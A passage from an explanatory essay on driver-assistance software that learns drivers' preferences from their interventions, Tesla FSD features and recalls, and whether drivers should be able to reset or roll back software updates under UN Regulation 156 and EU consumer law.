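The preference also depended on the situation, and was clearly more defensive for lane changes in front of a fast-approaching car and for left turns at traffic lights. In another task, a car ahead slowed down and forced a lane change, and several students drove more cautiously than the defensive car. One of them watched a replay of their own driving and remarked that it left more room than they would have.

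The experiment was small, with 15 mostly young participants. It used a classroom projector and gave no sensation of movement, which makes speed hard to judge. The statistical test also appears to have counted each person's ratings on the four tasks as separate observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

However, another simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), later found similar results. Participants again misjudged which style was theirs. They gave their own style mediocre ratings, generally well below those for a passive style and for one that followed the lane as if on rails. They also had trouble telling the styles apart, so small differences between styles may matter less to people than designers assume. *MAVERIC* (2023) builds on this line of research with software that models a person's own style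 and can then make the car more or less aggressive relative to it, because the person may not want an exact copy.

If these findings hold on real roads, a car that imitates its driver will tend to be too aggressive for her when she is no longer driving. Overrides are probably better evidence of how she wants to be driven than her manual driving is, because they are reactions to being driven. For example, if she eases off at 118 km/h when driving herself but brakes at 112 when the car is driving, software that only imitates her manual driving would miss the difference. This also counts slightly against CoP-ACC, because 88 of its 140 training examples come from the trip without cruise control.

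### What Tesla's cars remember

Tesla has announced more learning from drivers' interventions than it has delivered. In June 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, promised that upcoming releases of Full Self-Driving would remember where a driver likes to park at home, at the office or at a school. According to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Will Soon Remember Your Parking Preferences, Says Musk* (2026), he was replying to an owner who had let the car drive 96% of his recent mileage and took over only to back down an awkward ramp into his garage. Musk claimed that parking at the destination was by far the most common reason for interventions, but Tesla North reports no figures to support this.

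In July he went further and wrote that cars would begin to remember each driver's interventions and match her preferences. This time an owner had complained that his Tesla kept leaving the carpool lane or the fast lane to join slower traffic. Carpool lanes are reserved for cars with passengers, and *马斯克：特斯拉FSD将记住驾驶员操作习惯，实现个性化自动驾驶* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, notes that Tesla already has a setting for them. "Yes" makes the car use such a lane wherever there is one, "No" keeps it out, and "Auto" uses the cabin camera to check whether enough people are on board. Drivers could therefore already give a command about carpool lanes, which were half of the complaint.

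The July release that added the question about interventions also made the car save the driver's preferred kind of parking and position for each destination. This is useful, but the driver makes these choices on a screen, so the car doesn't have to infer why somebody grabbed the wheel.

Version 15 comes closer to what Musk described. It reached a first group of American owners on 21 November 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *FSD V15*. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports that Musk expected a wide release in December. The release notes, which Freedom Bunker's *Tesla Rolls Out “GTA-Style” Reality View For Full Self-Driving* (2026) reproduces, describe a function that slows the car when it detects a speed camera. The driver can cancel the slowdown by pressing the accelerator or choosing a faster profile. If she cancels it twice at the same camera, the car saves the location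 and stops slowing down there. She can delete saved cameras from a list in the settings.

This car does learn from interventions, and in some ways it does so well. The rule can be explained in a sentence, it affects only one place, and the driver can look up what the car has learned. Its weakness is that it seems to count cancellations and ignore the times when she lets the car slow down. Suppose she passes a camera on 250 working days a year, cancels one slowdown in 50, perhaps because a van is too close behind her, and accepts the rest. If the two cancellations can be months apart, there is a 96% chance that the car will stop slowing for that camera within the year, and she may only find out when she is fined for speeding.

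The version 15 notes also mention parking based on the driver's own history. Navigation instead learns from the routes of other Tesla drivers, according to Nedelea in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*. Such a model may improve the average route, but a driver who always avoids one junction for her own reasons has little influence on the model.

The notes list no general memory for the driver's lane changes or speed corrections. *Tesla Just Confirmed Max Speed Control Is Not Coming Back to FSD*, an article by the Tesla accessories seller EVANNEX, describes a system that would remember every tap on the accelerator, but it doesn't attribute this description to Tesla. 赵 (2026) noted in *特斯拉FSD更懂车主了！马斯克剧透智驾新进展，正个性化学习车主驾驶偏好* that, as of July, Tesla had not disclosed whether drivers sharing a car would have separate preferences, or whether the learning would take place in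 the car or on Tesla's servers.

### Can learning replace a command?

After Tesla removed the driver's speed offset, its head of AI, Elluswamy, presented learned preferences as the better approach. This view has some merit, because people are poor at describing how they want to be driven, as the students who failed to recognise their own driving show. A driver may feel that the car brakes too late at traffic lights without knowing the distance in metres, and few would want to draw an acceleration curve on a touchscreen. For such preferences, software that observes a driver's reactions may get closer to what she wants than a menu would. It also helps the many drivers who never open the menu.

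A driver who wants to go no faster than 110 km/h, by contrast, knows the number and can enter it within seconds. If she has to teach it to the car by braking, the car will act late. Suppose the car slows down for good only once its estimated probability that she wants lower speeds exceeds 0.9. In the example above, that takes two brakings on a clear road. If each braking might equally well have been due to a hazard the car missed, it takes ten brakings. Until then, the car keeps driving faster than she wants, and she is responsible for its speed.

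The driver also can't look up what the car has learned. A set speed of 110 is shown on the display, but if a car with learned preferences drives at 118, she can't tell whether it learned this from her, is following the traffic or has behaved differently since the last update. She therefore doesn't know whether to brake more often, choose another profile or complain to the manufacturer.

It is also hard for a car to learn temporary preferences. A driver with a carsick friend on board may want the car to take bends gently for one afternoon. Her braking doesn't show why she wants this or for how long, so the car might ignore it, or still be taking corners slowly a week later.

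A spoken request could convey both. Tesla drivers can already switch the carpool-lane setting by voice, and Electrek (2026) reported in June that Musk expected owners would soon be able to talk to Full Self-Driving through Grok, the chatbot in their cars. Speech can also be ambiguous, since "a bit slower" could mean 2 km/h or 20. But the car can show its interpretation, for example "maximum 100 km/h until you park", and the driver can correct it before it takes effect. When the car learns a preference from her interventions, she usually discovers a misunderstanding only after the car has acted on it.

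Learning works best for choices the driver has not specified, and an explicit command should override a learned preference. If the driver has capped the speed at 110 and the software estimates her preferred speed at 118, the car should do 110.

### Controls over what the car learns

Even a driver who is happy for her car to learn needs some control over the process. The most basic control is a way to see what the car has learned about her. Genesis shows the driver the learned settings of its cruise control, and Tesla shows a list of saved cameras for one small function. A useful display would show each preference in familiar terms, such as "following distance 1.9 seconds", with the date of the last change.

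How easily a car can show the driver what it has learned depends on the method. Xu and colleagues plan to translate their predicted curves into ordinary cruise-control parameters, such as the time gap, which a driver could read and understand. In a neural network, a preference is spread over millions of weights, so there is no single number to show. The manufacturer could still display the car's behaviour, such as its typical speed over the past month on roads with a limit of 110.

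She should also be able to correct what she sees, and the correction has to last. Suppose she changes the learned gap from 1.9 to 2.2 seconds. If the car goes on learning as before, her next few trips in dense traffic may pull the gap back to 1.9, and she has won nothing but a short delay. A value that she has entered by hand should stay where it is until she changes it or agrees to the car's suggestion. (Deleting everything the car has learned is a more drastic step, and raises questions of its own.)

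Some trips are poor examples of what a driver normally wants, such as when she is towing a caravan, driving through snow, rushing to a hospital or teaching her son to drive. A button that pauses learning until the car is next parked would keep these trips out of the record. The software could also pause learning by itself when it detects a trailer or a slippery road, as long as it tells her. Missing one unusual trip hardly slows the learning.

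A car with several drivers needs a separate record for each one. Suppose one partner keeps a gap of 2.5 seconds and the other 1.2, and both drive equally often. A car that pools their data learns a gap of about 1.85 seconds. At 108 km/h, that is 55 metres, while one partner prefers 75 and the other 36. Both will keep overriding the car, and their overrides will cancel out. To keep the records apart, the car has to know who is driving, for example from a phone or seat profile, and use a neutral setting when it doesn't.

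The last control limits what the car may learn. Kia excludes cruising speed, and Hyundai claims that its algorithm avoids learning unsafe patterns. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *Otomotivde yapay zekâ kişiselleşiyor* raises the question of whether a Tesla will count interventions that don't strictly follow the rules as preferences. If a driver presses the accelerator every time her car slows to 30 outside a school, a purely statistical system would learn to drive faster there.

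When the driver overrides the car to speed outside the school, she is watching the street and deciding for that occasion. If the car learns to speed for her, it will also do so when she isn't watching. The manufacturer should therefore prevent the car from learning to exceed the speed limit or to follow closer than a safe minimum distance. Within those limits, the driver could set narrower ones, for instance by allowing the car to learn longer gaps from her but never shorter ones.

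## Resetting learned preferences and undoing software updates

A driver who notices that her car follows more closely than it did last month may want the old behaviour back. She could reset what the car has learned about her, return a setting such as the following distance to its earlier value or, if the manufacturer allows it, roll back the software.

A reset suits a driver who has bought a used car, or whose car has adapted to a summer of towing a caravan. If a family member changed a setting, changing it back is enough. If the manufacturer's update caused the change, the driver may need a rollback, and a reset could make things worse.

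### Why a reset may not bring back last month's car

Suppose a cruise control calculates its following gap from two numbers:

gap = default in the manufacturer's shared model + correction learned from the driver

In March the default is 1.8 seconds, and the car has learned to add 0.4 seconds for this driver. In April an update lowers the default to 1.5 seconds. The driver assumes the car has learned something wrong and resets the learned preference.

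| Situation | Default | Learned correction | Gap | Distance at 108 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1.8 s | 0.4 s | 2.2 s | 66 m |
| After the April update | 1.5 s | 0.4 s | 1.9 s | 57 m |
| Update, then a reset | 1.5 s | 0 | 1.5 s | 45 m |
| Update, then a rollback | 1.8 s | 0.4 s | 2.2 s | 66 m |
| Update, a month of new learning, then a rollback | 1.8 s | 0.7 s | 2.5 s | 75 m |

The reset removes the learned correction, which was the only part of the calculation that reflected her preference. In the last row, she keeps the new version for a month, and the car learns a larger correction that brings the gap back to 2.2 seconds. When she then rolls back, that correction makes the gap too long. A rollback therefore restores the March behaviour only if the car also restores what it had learned by March. Manufacturers could do this by saving a dated copy of the learned preferences with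 each version.

Restoring an old setting works best when the setting is a physical quantity. If a driver can enter a following gap of 2.2 seconds by hand, that value should mean the same before and after a software update, whereas the name of a driving profile may not.

If the manufacturer has already used a driver's trips to train the model shared by all its cars, resetting her own car doesn't remove their influence on that model. A full reset may also erase preferences the car learned over years, so it should let her save a copy first or delete one preference at a time.

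### How a car installs an update and goes back

For a wireless update, the car downloads a package and checks the manufacturer's digital signature, which shows who produced the file and that nobody has altered it. The car then installs and activates the new version, usually while parked.

One common design gives a car's computer two storage areas. The computer runs from one while writing the new software version to the other, and switches over at the next start. If the new version fails to start, the computer switches back. Switching back is quick, but it can restore only the previous version, because the next update overwrites the older copy. To restore an earlier one, the car would have to download an old version that the manufacturer still supplies.

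The computers in a car also depend on each other. *The Digitalisation Of Cars And The New Digital Consumer Contract Law* cites a UNECE estimate of up to 150 control units and about 100 million lines of code per car. Suppose an update changes how the camera sends distances to the braking computer. If only the braking computer goes back to its old version, it may misinterpret the camera's data. If ten computers could each run either the old or the new version, the manufacturer would have 1,024 combinations to test. The manufacturer therefore has good reason to roll back the whole set, even if the driver dislikes only one function.

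Security is another obstacle to undoing an update. An old version with a known weakness still carries a valid signature, so an attacker who managed to install it would reopen the weakness. To prevent this, a device can store a minimum version number that only goes up and reject anything older, even if the owner is the one installing it.

A manufacturer that blocks old software can still restore the old driving behaviour by reissuing the old driving model under a new version number, with the latest security fixes. Security is therefore a sound reason to stop drivers installing old software themselves, but a weaker reason to refuse them the old behaviour.

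### What UN Regulation 156 asks of manufacturers

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers software updates to vehicles. In a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, Zastrow (2021) said the regulation's objective is to ensure that a car's software complies with its type approval and stays compliant.

The regulation requires a manufacturer to have a certificate for its update management system, and the certificate is valid for at most three years. Before issuing an update, the manufacturer must check that the update is compatible with the last known configuration of the cars receiving it. It must also assess whether the update adds or changes functions compared with the car the authority approved, and record each update's purpose and effects.

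The UN (2021) text requires a car to be able to restore the previous software version or enter a safe state after a failed or interrupted wireless update. An update that installs correctly counts as a success even if it makes the car follow too closely, so this rule doesn't help a driver who dislikes the result.

The regulation requires that, before an update, the "vehicle user" can find out its purpose, how it will change the vehicle's functions, how long it will take and what will be unavailable during the update. Afterwards, the user must be able to find out whether it succeeded and what it changed. The regulation does not require the user's consent, and its specifications include no right to refuse or reverse an update, though they don't forbid manufacturers from offering either option.

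Even the right to information does not clearly guarantee that the driver is informed. The UN definition of a vehicle user includes the driver and the owner, but also authorised technicians and the manufacturer's own employees. If the rule is read literally, a manufacturer could comply by informing only its own staff. An approval authority might well reject that reading, but naming the driver in the rule would remove the ambiguity.

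The rules are still developing. GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposal to align the update requirements for Level 2 and Level 3 systems with the technical specifications of Regulation 156.

### Tesla's withdrawal of version 10.3

Tesla has shown that a manufacturer can reverse an update quickly when it wants to. In October 2021 it was preparing to release version 10.3 of Full Self-Driving Beta to a limited group of drivers. NDTV reports that Musk announced a short delay because internal testing had found a "regression in some left turns at traffic lights".

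Tesla released the version late the same day, 23 October. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021), complaints of false collision warnings and needless emergency braking began the next morning. Within hours, the company cancelled the update for cars that had not installed it. On affected cars, it switched off collision warnings and emergency braking, returned the software to the nearest available version, or did both.

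By that evening, Tesla's engineers had reproduced the fault. When a car woke from a low-power mode, two of its chips could stop communicating. The neural networks that process video then ran less consistently and could miscalculate the speed of other vehicles, so the car braked for a danger that didn't exist. Tesla began sending out a corrected version on Monday morning and declared a recall on Tuesday.

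The first report covered 11,704 cars, and Tesla raised the number to 11,728 in December. By 29 October, all but 17 had the corrected version or a later one. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 U.S. Vehicles Over Software Communication Error* (2021) quotes the US road-safety regulator NHTSA describing the first step as having "uninstalled" the release.

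Tesla carried out this rollback, and drivers had little say in it. The Drive's *Tesla Pulls FSD Beta Update, Issues Quick Fix After Harsh Driver Feedback* reports that many drivers panicked because they thought they had lost their place in the test programme. One driver's car braked for a phantom object and tried to steer around it while Autopilot was off, so leaving the assistance off did not prevent the fault. Until the corrected version arrived, the cars on which Tesla had disabled emergency braking lacked a protection that their drivers may have wanted.

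### Whether consumer law lets a driver keep the old version

EU consumer law comes closer to offering a choice, though probably not for most of the software in a car. *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) covers digital content and services, such as apps and streaming. Article 19 applies when a trader supplies them over a period of time and changes them beyond what is needed to meet the contract and what buyers can normally expect.

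The contract must allow such a change and give a valid reason for it. The change must not cost the consumer anything extra, and the trader must explain it clearly. If the change harms her use of the product in more than a minor way, the trader must inform her reasonably far in advance. She can then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later.

She loses this right to end the contract if the trader lets her keep the unmodified version at no extra cost and that version still meets the legal requirements. According to the preamble of the European Union law, the trader decides whether to offer the old version, and harm should be judged objectively, by what is normal for products of the same type. A driver would probably fail that test if she simply missed the way her car used to brake, but she would have a better case if the car had lost its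 speed cap.

But software built into a car normally falls under a different law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/771* (2019) on the sale of goods. It covers digital content that comes with a product under the sales contract and that the product needs to perform its functions. If it is unclear whether the sales contract includes the software, the law presumes that it does.

Rott argues that a car's functions include everything the parties agreed on and everything a buyer can reasonably expect, partly from advertising. On that reading, lane keeping or other assistance that the seller advertised with the car is necessary for its functions and part of the sale, even though the car can drive without it. The law firm Hogan Lovells takes a similar view of connected services and doesn't expect wireless delivery to change it.

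Rott points out that only the directive on digital content gives traders a right to modify what they have supplied. The sales directive has no counterpart to Article 19 of that directive, so it doesn't give consumers the option of keeping the unmodified version either. It instead requires the seller to provide the updates needed to keep the car in conformity, including security updates.

If a buyer does not install such an update within a reasonable time, the seller is not liable for a fault caused solely by the missing update, as long as the seller told her about the update and the consequences of not installing it. The law therefore allows for owners who leave an update uninstalled, but it doesn't require manufacturers to give them that choice.

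If an update makes the car fall short of the contract, the owner may be able to demand repair or replacement, and in some cases a lower price or her money back. Repair could mean either a rollback or another update. Her claim is against the seller, which is often an independent dealer that had nothing to do with the software. Tesla is an exception because it sells its cars directly.

Suppose one driver buys a car with motorway assistance included, and her neighbour buys the same model without it and subscribes a year later. The neighbour's subscription may fall under the directive on digital content, so he could have a right to cancel it if an update makes the assistance much worse. The first driver would have to show that her car no longer conforms to the sales contract. This difference is strange, because both drivers use identical software. Rott warns that sellers might separate the contracts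 artificially to avoid liability, in which case the sales rules should still apply.

### How drivers adapt to changed behaviour

A driver learns when her car usually brakes, how it takes bends and which warnings she can ignore. Suppose it has always started braking 100 metres before a stationary queue, and after an update it starts at 75 metres. At 90 km/h, that is one second later. During that second, she doesn't know whether the car has detected the queue. She can brake, overriding a system that was about to work, or learn to wait, which leaves her one second less to react if the car ever fails to detect a queue.

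IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a three-year field study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 29 volunteers each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The study might seem to offer evidence on undoing software updates, because its cars received two updates. The first improved lane centring and the second improved attention reminders.

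One group drove before both updates, one between them and one after both. All three did more distracting things, such as eating or using a phone, with the assistance on than with it off. The first two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group was distracted for more than 30% of its assisted driving throughout.

No group drove both before and after an update, so the study did not test whether drivers notice a change, how long they take to adjust, or whether they make mistakes in the meantime. The researchers also changed how they recruited people and chose only frequent motorway drivers for the third group, so they could not attribute the differences in driving between the groups to the new software, as Ian Reagan, who led the study, acknowledged.

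A second experiment in the same IIHS account is more informative about habits, although it didn't involve an update. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of initial attention reminders rose by 26%, but the rate at which these escalated to stronger warnings fell by 64%, because the drivers had learned how long they could ignore the reminders.

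If people can adapt their behaviour to a reminder's timing within a month, some of them will probably be unprepared when an update changes the timing. Researchers could test this by following the same drivers before and after an update, delaying it for a randomly chosen half, and telling only some of the drivers what to expect.

### Should drivers have a right to roll back?

The main argument for such a right is that the driver supervises the car and is responsible for it. She may have spent a year learning where it makes mistakes, and a single update can make that knowledge useless. She also agreed to buy a car that behaved in a certain way, and her consent covers less of what the car does each time the manufacturer changes that behaviour without asking her.

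Going back to old software may be dangerous. In October 2020, Tesla released a version that could drive through some junctions with stop signs on every approach without coming to a complete stop. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) dates the decision to disable this function to 20 January 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA. A driver who returned to any version from the 15 months in between could have restored the function. InsideEVs describes a later recall of Full Self-Driving Beta, in which NHTSA found that the software could exceed speed limits or cross junctions unlawfully.

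Some drivers would have liked the rolling stop, but they cannot consent to it on behalf of a pedestrian at the junction. The same applies to the speed offset of up to 50% that Tesla's European drivers had until November 2026. If 5% of owners had insisted on keeping the faulty version 10.3 release, almost 600 cars might have continued to brake for no reason.

Old versions also need support. If updates came out monthly and users had a right to return to any version from the past two years, the manufacturer would have to prepare and test each security fix for about 24 versions. Limiting that right to the previous version would reduce the number to two.

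Owners who never install updates already create the same danger as owners who roll them back. This weakens the case against rollback where manufacturers let owners postpone updates indefinitely, but it is also an argument for making safety fixes compulsory. A rollback is itself a sudden change in the vehicle's behaviour, so a driver who goes back after six weeks has to adjust a second time.

A narrower right to undo updates would avoid most of these problems. For a limited time, a driver could return to the previous version if, for example, she disliked the new driving style. She could not do so if the update fixed a safety defect or a legal violation, such as rolling through stop signs, and the manufacturer would have to keep the security fixes in place.

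### Partial remedies

This narrower right works best if manufacturers deliver safety fixes separately from changes in driving style. That is fairly easy for a security hole in the operating system or a fault in communication between two chips, but much harder for a neural network. Retraining a network to stop braking for shadows may also change how closely it follows a lorry, and nobody can neatly separate the two effects. A manufacturer might also be tempted to label every change a safety fix, so an authority would need to be able to check this.

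Giving drivers better notice of an update would cost less than letting them undo it. Tesla announced a reduction in "minor tailgating behaviors" but did not say how far behind the next car the vehicle would now stay. Before a release, the manufacturer could run the old and new versions through the same simulated trips and publish the differences, for example "average gap at 110 km/h: 1.9 seconds, previously 1.5". Regulation 156 already requires information about changes to functions, and regulators could specify that this information include such figures. Averages can hide rare mistakes, but drivers would at least learn about changes they will meet every day.

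A trial period would let the driver judge the new version for herself. The car could keep the old version in its second storage area for, say, two weeks and let her switch back while parked. But she may not encounter the situation that matters during a short trial. If she meets a certain kind of junction once a month on average, she has only about a 37% chance of meeting it within two weeks. A month-long trial raises that to 63%, but the manufacturer then has to support both versions for longer.

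Manufacturers could also keep an old driving profile alongside the new ones. This would suit a driver who liked one style and doesn't care about the rest of the update. However, a profile may contain behaviour that an update has to remove. CarExpert links the rolling stop to Tesla's "Assertive" profile, which also followed other cars more closely and changed lanes more often. Tesla could have removed the rolling stop and kept the lane changes, but it could not have left the profile unchanged. The car may also drive differently when an old profile runs on a new network, just as the same learned correction produced a different gap after the April update.

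Limits are easier to preserve than profiles. A manufacturer can carry a cap of 110 km/h over from one version to the next, even if it retrains everything else. Tesla could restore the speed offset for its American drivers without undoing anything the network has learned since version 14.
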